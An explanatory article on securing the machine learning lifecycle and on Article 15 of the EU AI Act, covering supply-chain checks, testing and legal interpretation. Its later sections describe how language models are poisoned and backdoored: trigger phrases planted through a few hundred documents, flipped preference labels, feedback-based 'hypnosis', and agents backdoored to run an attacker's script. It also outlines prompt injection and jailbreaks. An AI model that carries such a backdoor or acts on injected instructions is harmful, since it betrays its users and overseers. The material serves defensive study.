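# Secure machine learning development: supply-chain checks, access control and adversarial testing, and their link to Article 15 of the EU AI Act

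## What is a secure machine learning development lifecycle, and what does it protect?

A secure machine learning development lifecycle is a way of building and running machine learning systems that guards every stage against deliberate interference, from data collection to the retirement of the model. Developers create a model, such as an X-ray classifier or a language model, by choosing a training procedure and feeding it examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The machine learning pipeline is the sequence of steps, tools and stores that turns data into a trained model and deploys it. An artefact is anything the pipeline consumes or produces, such as a dataset, a software package, a configuration or a file of weights. The lifecycle protects these artefacts, and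 through them the system's behaviour. For systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, Article 15 of its AI Act legally requires part of this protection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, against a tool that generated signatures of computer worms. In August 2022, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) organised the defences by stage of a typical lifecycle in the first version of its *Principles for the security of machine learning*. Joint guidelines endorsed by 19 international partners followed in November 2023, and the British government based DSIT's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* on them.

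### The pipeline, stage by stage

*Securing the ML Lifecycle* (Kempka and Schaad, 2022) describes a hospital that wants to use its own records to improve a commercial, pre-trained model for reading medical images. The radiology department sends data to a cloud platform, where a vendor regularly retrains and updates the model. Even this simple setup has all the stages in the table below. Fine-tuning, in the third row, means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

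| Stage | Artefacts | Who could alter or steal them |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw data, labels, records of origin | Data suppliers, labellers, owners of websites from which the team copies, intruders in the data store |
| Choice of packages and base model | Software libraries, pre-trained weights | Package maintainers, impostors who publish under a similar name, anyone who uploads to a public model hub |
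| Training or fine-tuning | Training code, configuration, intermediate and final weights | Staff and accounts with access, the cloud operator, malicious code inside a library |
| Evaluation | Test data, test scripts, results | Anyone who can edit the test data or the results |
| Release | Packaged model file, documentation, list of approved versions | Anyone who can publish, overwrite or copy a version |
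| Operation | Inputs, outputs, standing instructions, documents the model reads, logs | Users, outsiders who write those documents, administrators |
| Retraining | Data and feedback from operation, new weights | Any user whose data flows back into training |

The people in the first row have more power than their place in an organisation would suggest. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, the updated version of the 2022 document, points out that whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. Some of these people are unknown to the team. A publisher may distribute a large dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content. Inspecting the data does not always reveal tampering. Kempka and Schaad cite work on images that look normal at full size but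 turn into a different picture when the pipeline scales them down for training.

NCSC treats the training environment as a high-value target because training brings the team's most valuable assets together with outside software and models, and damage done there can spread through the rest of the application's life. Evaluation gets less attention than it should. Teams often compare a model's results with those on a reference dataset. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns, in guidance co-signed by seven foreign partner agencies, that this comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data too.

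Retraining returns a model to the first stage of the lifecycle. For example, a system that detects attacks on industrial machinery often needs retraining on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later ignores a real attack. The NCSC advises teams to treat a retrained model as a new model, so the earlier checks have to run again.

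It is easy to lose track of who is responsible for all this. The joint guidelines of 2023, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, name two parties, a "provider", who handles data, development, deployment and maintenance, and a "user". Kempka and Schaad count more, because the training data, the training code, the trained model, the code that queries it and the query itself may each have a different owner, and all of them may be on a computer that belongs to someone else. In the hospital example, neither the hospital nor the vendor can see the whole pipeline alone.

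### The attacks

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can happen during data collection or retraining. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam messages full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter that trained on them began to block legitimate mail. That attack made the filter less accurate overall. Other poisoning attacks leave overall accuracy intact and change the model's answer only for a few chosen cases, which makes them much harder to notice.

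In Article 15, *model poisoning* means tampering with pre-trained components that a developer then uses in training, so the attack enters with the base model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. This includes attacks on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and one of them submits a malicious update.

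Either kind of poisoning can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. BadNets, the original demonstration from 2017, added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then gave the wrong label to any image with the patch. An attacker plants the backdoor before release and triggers it in operation. In between, the model can pass every accuracy test that does not contain the trigger.

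An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Much of the literature calls using one an evasion attack. The attack takes place at the operation stage and requires no access to training. In well-known demonstrations, image classifiers misclassified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

*Prompt injection* also happens in operation, and it targets language models. The attacker places instructions in the model's input to make it act against its intended use. This is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that an attacker typed into a data field. An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in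 material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. The victim of an indirect injection may be an honest user who asked for a summary.

*Confidentiality attacks* (listed under "privacy" in the NIST taxonomy) extract training data, model weights or other protected information from a system. Attackers can steal files at any stage from data collection onwards. Once the model is released, they can also send it ordinary queries and study its answers. This may allow them to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, recover pieces of that data, or build a working copy of the model. In the hospital's case, learning that a patient's scan was in the training set could reveal a diagnosis.

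### Why ordinary software security is necessary and falls short

Machine learning systems are software and can fail in all the ways other software fails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that in 2024 a supply-chain compromise of a published AI library led its users to unknowingly install cryptocurrency-mining malware. Defending against exotic attacks does not make up for an unpatched server or a shared password, so code review, patching, multi-factor authentication and access logs are still necessary.

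These measures are not enough for machine learning, because its supply chain is longer. In *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, Herpig (2020) observed that ordinary applications depend on developer tools, libraries and general-purpose hardware, while machine learning adds specialised hardware and a data pipeline. He also cited an industry study from May 2020 in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. That figure is old, but the reason for it remains. Software teams rely on static analysis, which checks source code for known kinds of error, and on unit tests, which run a small part of a program and compare its output with the expected answer. Kempka and Schaad argue that these methods cannot guarantee the quality of training data, training code or trained models.

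BadNets demonstrates a kind of backdoor that code review cannot detect. The training script for a backdoored classifier can be identical to the script for a clean one, because only the training images differ. A reviewer could inspect the trained model instead, but it is a file of numbers, often many millions of them, with nothing to indicate which ones affect which behaviour.

Models are hard to repair for the same reason. In conventional software, a developer can often find the faulty line and correct it, but a model's unwanted behaviour generally can't be traced to one place. The team has to remove some of the weights, fine-tune the model or retrain it from clean data. The options short of retraining are unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning, and others in which backdoors survived additional safety training.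 Retraining is also risky, as NCSC notes, because a model can lose correct behaviour when the data changes. The team therefore needs to re-evaluate the whole model after fixing a single flaw.

Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. The evidence for most defences is therefore that they have worked so far, which is the main reason testing is so important in the machine learning version of the lifecycle.

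### The basic tools

A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. The hospital might write one for an outsider who can only submit images and read the results, and another for a labelling contractor who can mislabel scans but never sees the model. These call for different defences, since limiting the number of queries would hinder the outsider but not the contractor. The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers assume it to learn how the system performs in the worst case. They use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat, for the same reason. A claim that a model is "robust"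 is incomplete without the threat model it assumes.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or a dataset of several terabytes. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The publisher posts the hash, the downloader computes it again from the file that arrived, and a mismatch means something changed on the way. This check can't detect an attacker who controls the publisher's web page and replaces both the file and the hash.

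A *digital signature* fixes much of that weakness. The maker holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The maker computes the signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. An attacker now has to steal the secret key or trick the downloader into trusting the wrong public key.

According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, hashes and signatures verify data against its source but do not cover changes that someone made before publication. *Provenance*, a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made, is meant to cover that earlier history. The record is only as reliable as the people and machines that write it, so developers increasingly want it as an *attestation*, a signed statement about the artefact.

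*Least privilege* means that each person, account and program has only the access its task requires. In machine learning, this includes people a security team might overlook, such as data labellers. If an organisation cannot vet its labellers, NCSC suggests splitting the dataset into segments so that no single labeller has access to all of it. This limits the damage a dishonest labeller can do but does not prevent it.

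A *release gate* is a check that an artefact must pass before it moves to the next stage of the pipeline. Some gates are automatic, such as a script that recomputes a hash and halts on a mismatch. Others need human judgement, such as the formal security review that NCSC recommends before a model goes into production. Gates are also needed where data enters the pipeline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems until it has passed basic tests. It also advises them to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved.

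### Three questions about an artefact

If the hospital downloads a new base model, its staff will want to know whether it is "secure", which involves three separate questions: whether the file is the one its maker published, whether it is safe to load, and whether the model behaves well under attack. Staff can learn very little about one of these from a good answer to another.

Hashes and signatures verify authenticity. A valid signature on a poisoned model proves only that the model came from its maker, who may have unknowingly trained it on bad data.

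Whether a model is safe to load depends on its file format. Some formats can carry executable code, which runs on the hospital's computer as soon as someone opens the file. NCSC notes that an attacker can exploit a model file without affecting the model itself, so the model may still produce excellent diagnoses while malware runs. Formats that store only numbers avoid this danger, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends them wherever possible. They don't protect against backdoors, because a backdoor is stored in the model's numbers.

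Staff have to test how the model behaves under attack by the kinds of attackers identified in their threat model. These tests cannot prove that the model is secure, because they cover only the attacks the testers tried on the version they had, and researchers keep finding new attacks. A matching hash, by contrast, stays valid as long as the file does not change. NCSC tells designers to assume that complete security cannot be achieved and to plan what the rest of the system will do when the model fails.

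## What does Article 15 of the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or to assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 15 sets the requirements for their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must meet these requirements. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

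Article 15 contains no numbers or test procedures. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that the Act, like older EU product law, states the required result and leaves the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked for those standards by April 2025, but they were not delivered in time. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, so for now development teams have to work largely from the text of the law.

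### The five paragraphs

The European Commission publishes the official text online as *Article 15*. Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that a provider must design and develop a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It does not mention cybersecurity, though the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it. Under paragraph 3, the provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

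The choice of metric affects how good a model appears. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as leaving the choice of metric to the provider. They think this also affects robustness, which researchers often measure as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered test data. A provider could therefore make a model look more robust by picking a favourable metric.

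Paragraph 4 requires the provider to take technical and organisational measures against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. These measures may include backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lending system may learn only from the repayments of people it accepted, so it gets no data on whether it was wrong to reject the others.

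Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The paragraph ends with a list of attacks specific to AI.

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's word | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
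| Cause of the trouble | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | Deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Closest term in research | Non-adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness, along with general computer security |

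### What the Act means by robustness

Engineers can easily misread the last row of the table. In machine learning research, "adversarial robustness" means a model's resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose, so an engineer who has tested a classifier against adversarial examples will naturally file the results under "robustness". In the Act, they belong mainly under cybersecurity. Robustness in the Act means resistance to problems that nobody caused on purpose, such as a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images from the old one. A provider who confuses the two meanings could end up with two sets of evidence on attacks and none on faults.

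Nolte and colleagues trace the confusion to the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved resistance to attack to cybersecurity. But Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still follows the guidelines and describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use. Recitals are not strictly binding, so the division in Article 15 should prevail. Recital 76 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports that division by describing cybersecurity as protection against "malicious third parties", who can exploit training data.

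The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 makes the division less clear, because it counts accidental events as cyber threats and a certificate under it can help show compliance with Article 15.

The same defect can fall under either paragraph. For example, wrong labels on chest scans in a training set are a robustness problem if a labeller made mistakes, but a cybersecurity problem (data poisoning) if the labeller mislabelled them on purpose. The team that finds the wrong labels may never learn which happened, so it makes sense to run one check on the labels and use the result for both paragraphs.

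The two paragraphs also seem to demand different levels of protection. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the wording that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter, and suggest this is because providers can largely control faults but not attackers. Their reading is plausible, but the practical difference is probably small. Other articles limit even "as resilient as possible" by letting the provider balance the requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk.

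### The attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 ends with a list of five items: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It describes adversarial examples broadly, as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. Article 15 does not define the five verbs, but data poisoning illustrates how they might differ. A team can prevent some poisoning by limiting who can write to the training data, and detect some of it by screening new records. It responds by halting training or withdrawing a model, and resolves the problem by removing the bad records and retraining. "Control for" is the vaguest of the five, but it could mean limiting the harm from undetected poisoning, for instance by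 having a radiologist also read every scan.

A provider who relies entirely on prevention would therefore have trouble showing compliance, unless the other four kinds of measure were inappropriate for that system. The required work also continues after release. A team can respond to an attack on a running system only if somebody is monitoring the system and has the authority to turn it off.

Nolte and colleagues read the list in paragraph 5 as non-exhaustive. A provider would be unwise to ignore prompt injection just because the paragraph does not name it. An instruction hidden in a web page is an input designed to make a model do the wrong thing, and it can alter the system's outputs. For similar reasons, Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, under cybersecurity.

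The first sentence of paragraph 5 covers "system vulnerabilities" in general, so Article 15 applies to ordinary security failures, such as an unpatched server or a stolen password, as much as to a poisoned dataset.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply to insiders. A labelling contractor has permission to work on the data, though not to corrupt it, and may not be a third party. But the list of attacks does not limit data poisoning to outsiders, so it is safer for providers to treat malicious insiders as covered.

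### How Articles 8 and 9 lead to testing

Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. For most systems that outsiders can attack, however, the neighbouring articles make it hard for a provider to defend treating such testing as optional.

Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet the requirements in its section of the Act, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process of finding and reducing risks. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse. It must then test the system to choose the right measures and to ensure that it complies with the section's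 requirements, which include Article 15.

So a provider has to test whether its system complies with Article 15(5). Ordinary test data contains no attacks, so it can't show whether the system resists them. If altered scans are a foreseeable risk for an X-ray classifier, the natural way to test its resistance is to run it on altered scans. The need for such adversarial tests is an inference from several articles, and how strongly it applies depends on the system. A model that only reads a sensor in a locked room gives an attacker fewer openings, so its provider could justify fewer tests.

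Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, and during development as appropriate. The provider has to measure the results against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. For the X-ray classifier, the metric might be the attack success rate, here the share of altered scans that the model gets wrong after getting the originals right. The provider might set the limit at 2% (an invented figure, since the Act gives none) for an attacker who can make small changes to an image but has no access to the weights. If the test then gives 6%, the provider should improve the model or add another safeguard, and test again. Setting the limit in advance keeps the provider from choosing one to fit the result.

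Article 9 allows some risk to remain if the provider judges it acceptable, so a system does not need perfect scores. Nolte and colleagues argue that security needs this leeway because nobody can foresee every type of attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Risk management has to continue after release, and the state of the art changes, so a defence that was reasonable at launch may no longer be so once researchers have published a way around it.

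The Act's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights also affects which risks take priority. If a competitor copies a model's weights, the provider may lose a great deal of money, but that loss alone would matter little under Article 9 if no one else is harmed. The theft is more serious if the weights reveal patients' data, or if the thief can use them to design better attacks on hospitals that use the model.

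### Terms that the Act leaves open

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most research on attacks concerns models. Besides the model, a system may have sensors, databases, a user interface and software that prepares the inputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Separate assessment is useful, but combining the results is difficult because components affect each other. In the image-scaling attack that Kempka and Schaad describe, a picture looks normal until the software shrinks it. The scaling software works as designed and the model may do well on its own tests, yet the two together are open to attack, so a provider also needs to test the whole system.

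The Act does not define "consistently" in paragraph 1 either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure how much a metric varies over time, so low variance could count as consistency. This works reasonably well for accuracy but is less suitable for security. A system that fails against every attack has no variance, and a newly invented attack can suddenly defeat a model that has not changed. For paragraph 5, consistency makes more sense as a duty to keep checking the system against current attacks.

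Article 15 uses the word "lifecycle", while the Act elsewhere uses "lifetime", and Nolte and colleagues consider whether the two mean the same. "Lifetime" could mean the period in which a system is in use, and "lifecycle" everything from design to decommissioning. But the Act exempts systems from its requirements while they are still in testing and development, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers consider Article 15 during design, even though an unfinished system does not yet have to meet it. This is sensible for security in any case, because providers cannot prevent data poisoning after training.

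The last item in the list of attacks, "model flaws", is the least clear. It isn't an attack, and the term has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software a flaw usually means a coding error, but the other items on the list work against models that have no such errors. Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as flaws that allow someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading keeps the term within security but gives testers little guidance, because almost any weakness an attacker can use would qualify.

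A more practical problem is that paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions, so it is unclear whether a provider must also vet labellers, separate duties or train staff. Paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, as do other EU laws that deal with security, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Nolte and colleagues find the omission less serious than it looks, because deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take organisational measures to follow its instructions for use.

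This helps little against poisoning, because a poisoned model is already compromised when a hospital receives it, and care with the instructions cannot repair it. A better argument is that paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient, whatever the means. If ten people share the password to the training data, the provider will struggle to show that the system is resilient, however good its technical defences are.

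### A test for AI-specific vulnerabilities

Paragraph 5 has a general rule for system vulnerabilities and a more detailed one for "AI specific vulnerabilities", but it does not explain how to tell which vulnerabilities are AI-specific. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the same system with a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by human experts, in place of the AI model. They consider a vulnerability AI-specific if it would disappear after this change.

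Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas in the Act. If a system that ranks job applications learns from a company's past hiring decisions, someone could tamper with those records so that the model learns to prefer graduates of a certain college. Replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove this vulnerability because there would be no training data to tamper with, so the test gives the right answer here.

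An applicant might add a paragraph of impressive keywords in white text on a white background. Human readers wouldn't see it, but the model would process it and rank the application higher. The trick would also work, perhaps even better, if a rule that counts keywords replaced the model, so under the test the vulnerability is not AI-specific. Yet the hidden text is an input designed to make an AI model err, which paragraph 5 lists as an adversarial example.

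The result depends on the choice of substitute and on how narrowly the vulnerability is described, and the test specifies neither. A substitute rule that ignored invisible text would have defeated the trick. "Hidden keywords raise the score" still holds after the replacement, but "this particular wording exploits the weights of this particular model" does not. The test is therefore useful for poisoning but unreliable for evasion. A provider should use it to find vulnerabilities missing from the list, not to argue that something on the list doesn't count.

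The provider of the ranking system has to deal with hidden text whatever it is labelled, because the general rule in paragraph 5 covers every system vulnerability. The label mainly affects whether the requirement for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks also applies.

### Who has to comply, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services or law enforcement, and poses a significant risk of harm. The second is that it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The X-ray model from the hospital example would normally fall into the second group because it is a medical device.

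Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that they have more time but not materially less work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the later deadlines.

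| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the areas of Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Components of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X |

As of October 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, so no authority has been able to enforce it, and every interpretation of it is a prediction.

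If a provider sells a high-risk system before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028, the requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's regulation, if even one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before that date, the provider can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2030 regardless.

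This gives providers an incentive to leave old designs alone, since they can avoid Article 15 by doing so but may have to comply in full if they rebuild a system to make it more secure. Retraining is a difficult case because the NCSC advises teams to treat a retrained model as a new one, but neither the amended rule nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining.

### Other changes in the 2026 regulation

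The wording of Article 15 is the same as before, but several other amendments affect when it applies and how a provider can comply.

The European Union's regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to EU machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in Annex I, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products. The provider of an X-ray model therefore cannot yet be sure how much of Article 15 will apply directly.

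A new definition of "safety component" also excludes AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Another amendment concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, though it must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the 2026 regulation copies it into the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15, so if the declaration leaves out data poisoning, the rule should not cover it either.

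The amendments that matter most for supply chains are in Article 25. A provider and the companies that supply it with models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If a different company becomes the provider of an existing system, the original provider must generally tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines.

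The duty to make a written agreement does not apply to those who publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A team that downloads an open-source library or a small image classifier from a public hub therefore has no right under this rule to information from the author, and has to do its own checks.

### Article 55 names adversarial testing

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, more than two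 years before the earliest date for Article 15.

Article 55 mentions adversarial testing and Article 15 does not, probably because the two articles cover very different things. Article 55 covers a small group of powerful models, and one method can reasonably be compulsory for all of them. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which range from simple credit-scoring models to surgical equipment, and the general duty to test in Article 9 leaves room for different methods. A less convincing explanation, though it has some force, is that the legislators left the term out of Article 15 because they did not want to require adversarial testing there.

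Article 55 also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" sets a lower bar, but point out that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use the same word in both articles, so the difference in the English wording is weak evidence. A larger difference is that Article 55 has no counterpart to Article 15(4), so the provider of a general-purpose model has no explicit duty to make it resistant to accidental faults, such as noisy data.

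When a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer must follow the rules for the model and the company must follow the rules for the system. The developer will have tested the model for systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Those tests are unlikely to show whether a recruitment tool based on the model can be fooled by white text in a job application, so the company that sells the tool has to test for that itself.

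## How can a team tell whether its training data has been tampered with?

Data poisoning is the first attack that Article 15(5) lists. A team can reliably detect changes to its training data if it made a trusted record of the data before the changes. None of the usual checks reliably finds data that was already bad when the team recorded it.

### How poisoning changes a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor, as in BadNets, by adding a mark to some training images and giving them a chosen label. Relabelling alone can have a similar effect. If someone relabels one clinic's tumour scans as "healthy", the model may learn to classify any scan with that clinic's watermark as healthy.

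An attacker can also try to make the model worse in general, and the damage then depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different fractions of corrupted material. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ = Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted fraction, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If C and a stay the same, an attacker facing a dataset twice as large needs twice as much corrupted text to do the same damage. Ordinary tests detect this kind of damage but miss a backdoor, which can also need far less data.

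### Outsiders, suppliers and users

The right checks depend on how the attacker reaches the data. *Optimus* (2025), a defence for chatbots, distinguishes three kinds of attacker: people who post on forums that developers copy, third parties who supply a dataset, and people who pose as ordinary users of a chatbot that keeps learning. The same division works for most systems.

An outsider who edits a public source never accesses the team's computers. They usually don't know which pages the team will copy or how it will filter them, so they have to spread their material widely and hope some of it gets through.

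A supplier or labeller can tamper with training data more easily because the team has asked for their data, and they may also control the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed set of human preferences, which are comparisons between answers that developers use to teach a language model what people like. The text stays the same, so a search for strange text won't find the flipped labels. A flipped label also looks like a difference of opinion, because honest annotators often disagree.

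Users can poison a system that learns from their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that requires only the ability to chat with a model and rate its answers. The attacker writes a prompt to which the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, and upvotes the answer they want to spread. If the developer trains on these votes, the model can start giving that answer to other users, even without the attacker's prompt. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, and honest feedback did not cancel it out. In the hospital example, anyone whose corrections are used in retraining could try something similar.

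### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that a percentage is the wrong measure. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

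The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

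They then tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Text was already noticeably worse at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed.

For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, they would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length. Because the number of documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, a bigger dataset offers little protection, and it gives the attacker more places to plant them.

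It also makes random inspection nearly useless. A dataset of this size might contain 250 million documents, so about one in a million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Few teams pretrain a language model, but many fine-tune one, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

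The backdoor in the experiment only made models produce gibberish, and one that does something more complex may need more documents. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the dataset themselves. Anthropic argues in its account of the study that getting material into the dataset was already the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

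### What later studies added

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script when it saw a certain kind of file path. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts.

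That result needed far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% was about 500,000 by the paper's figures. In single training runs with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the same measure of success was 20.0% with 500,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. For complex behaviours, the amount of poison still seems to matter a great deal. It remains unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because every model in this experiment trained on the same amount of text.

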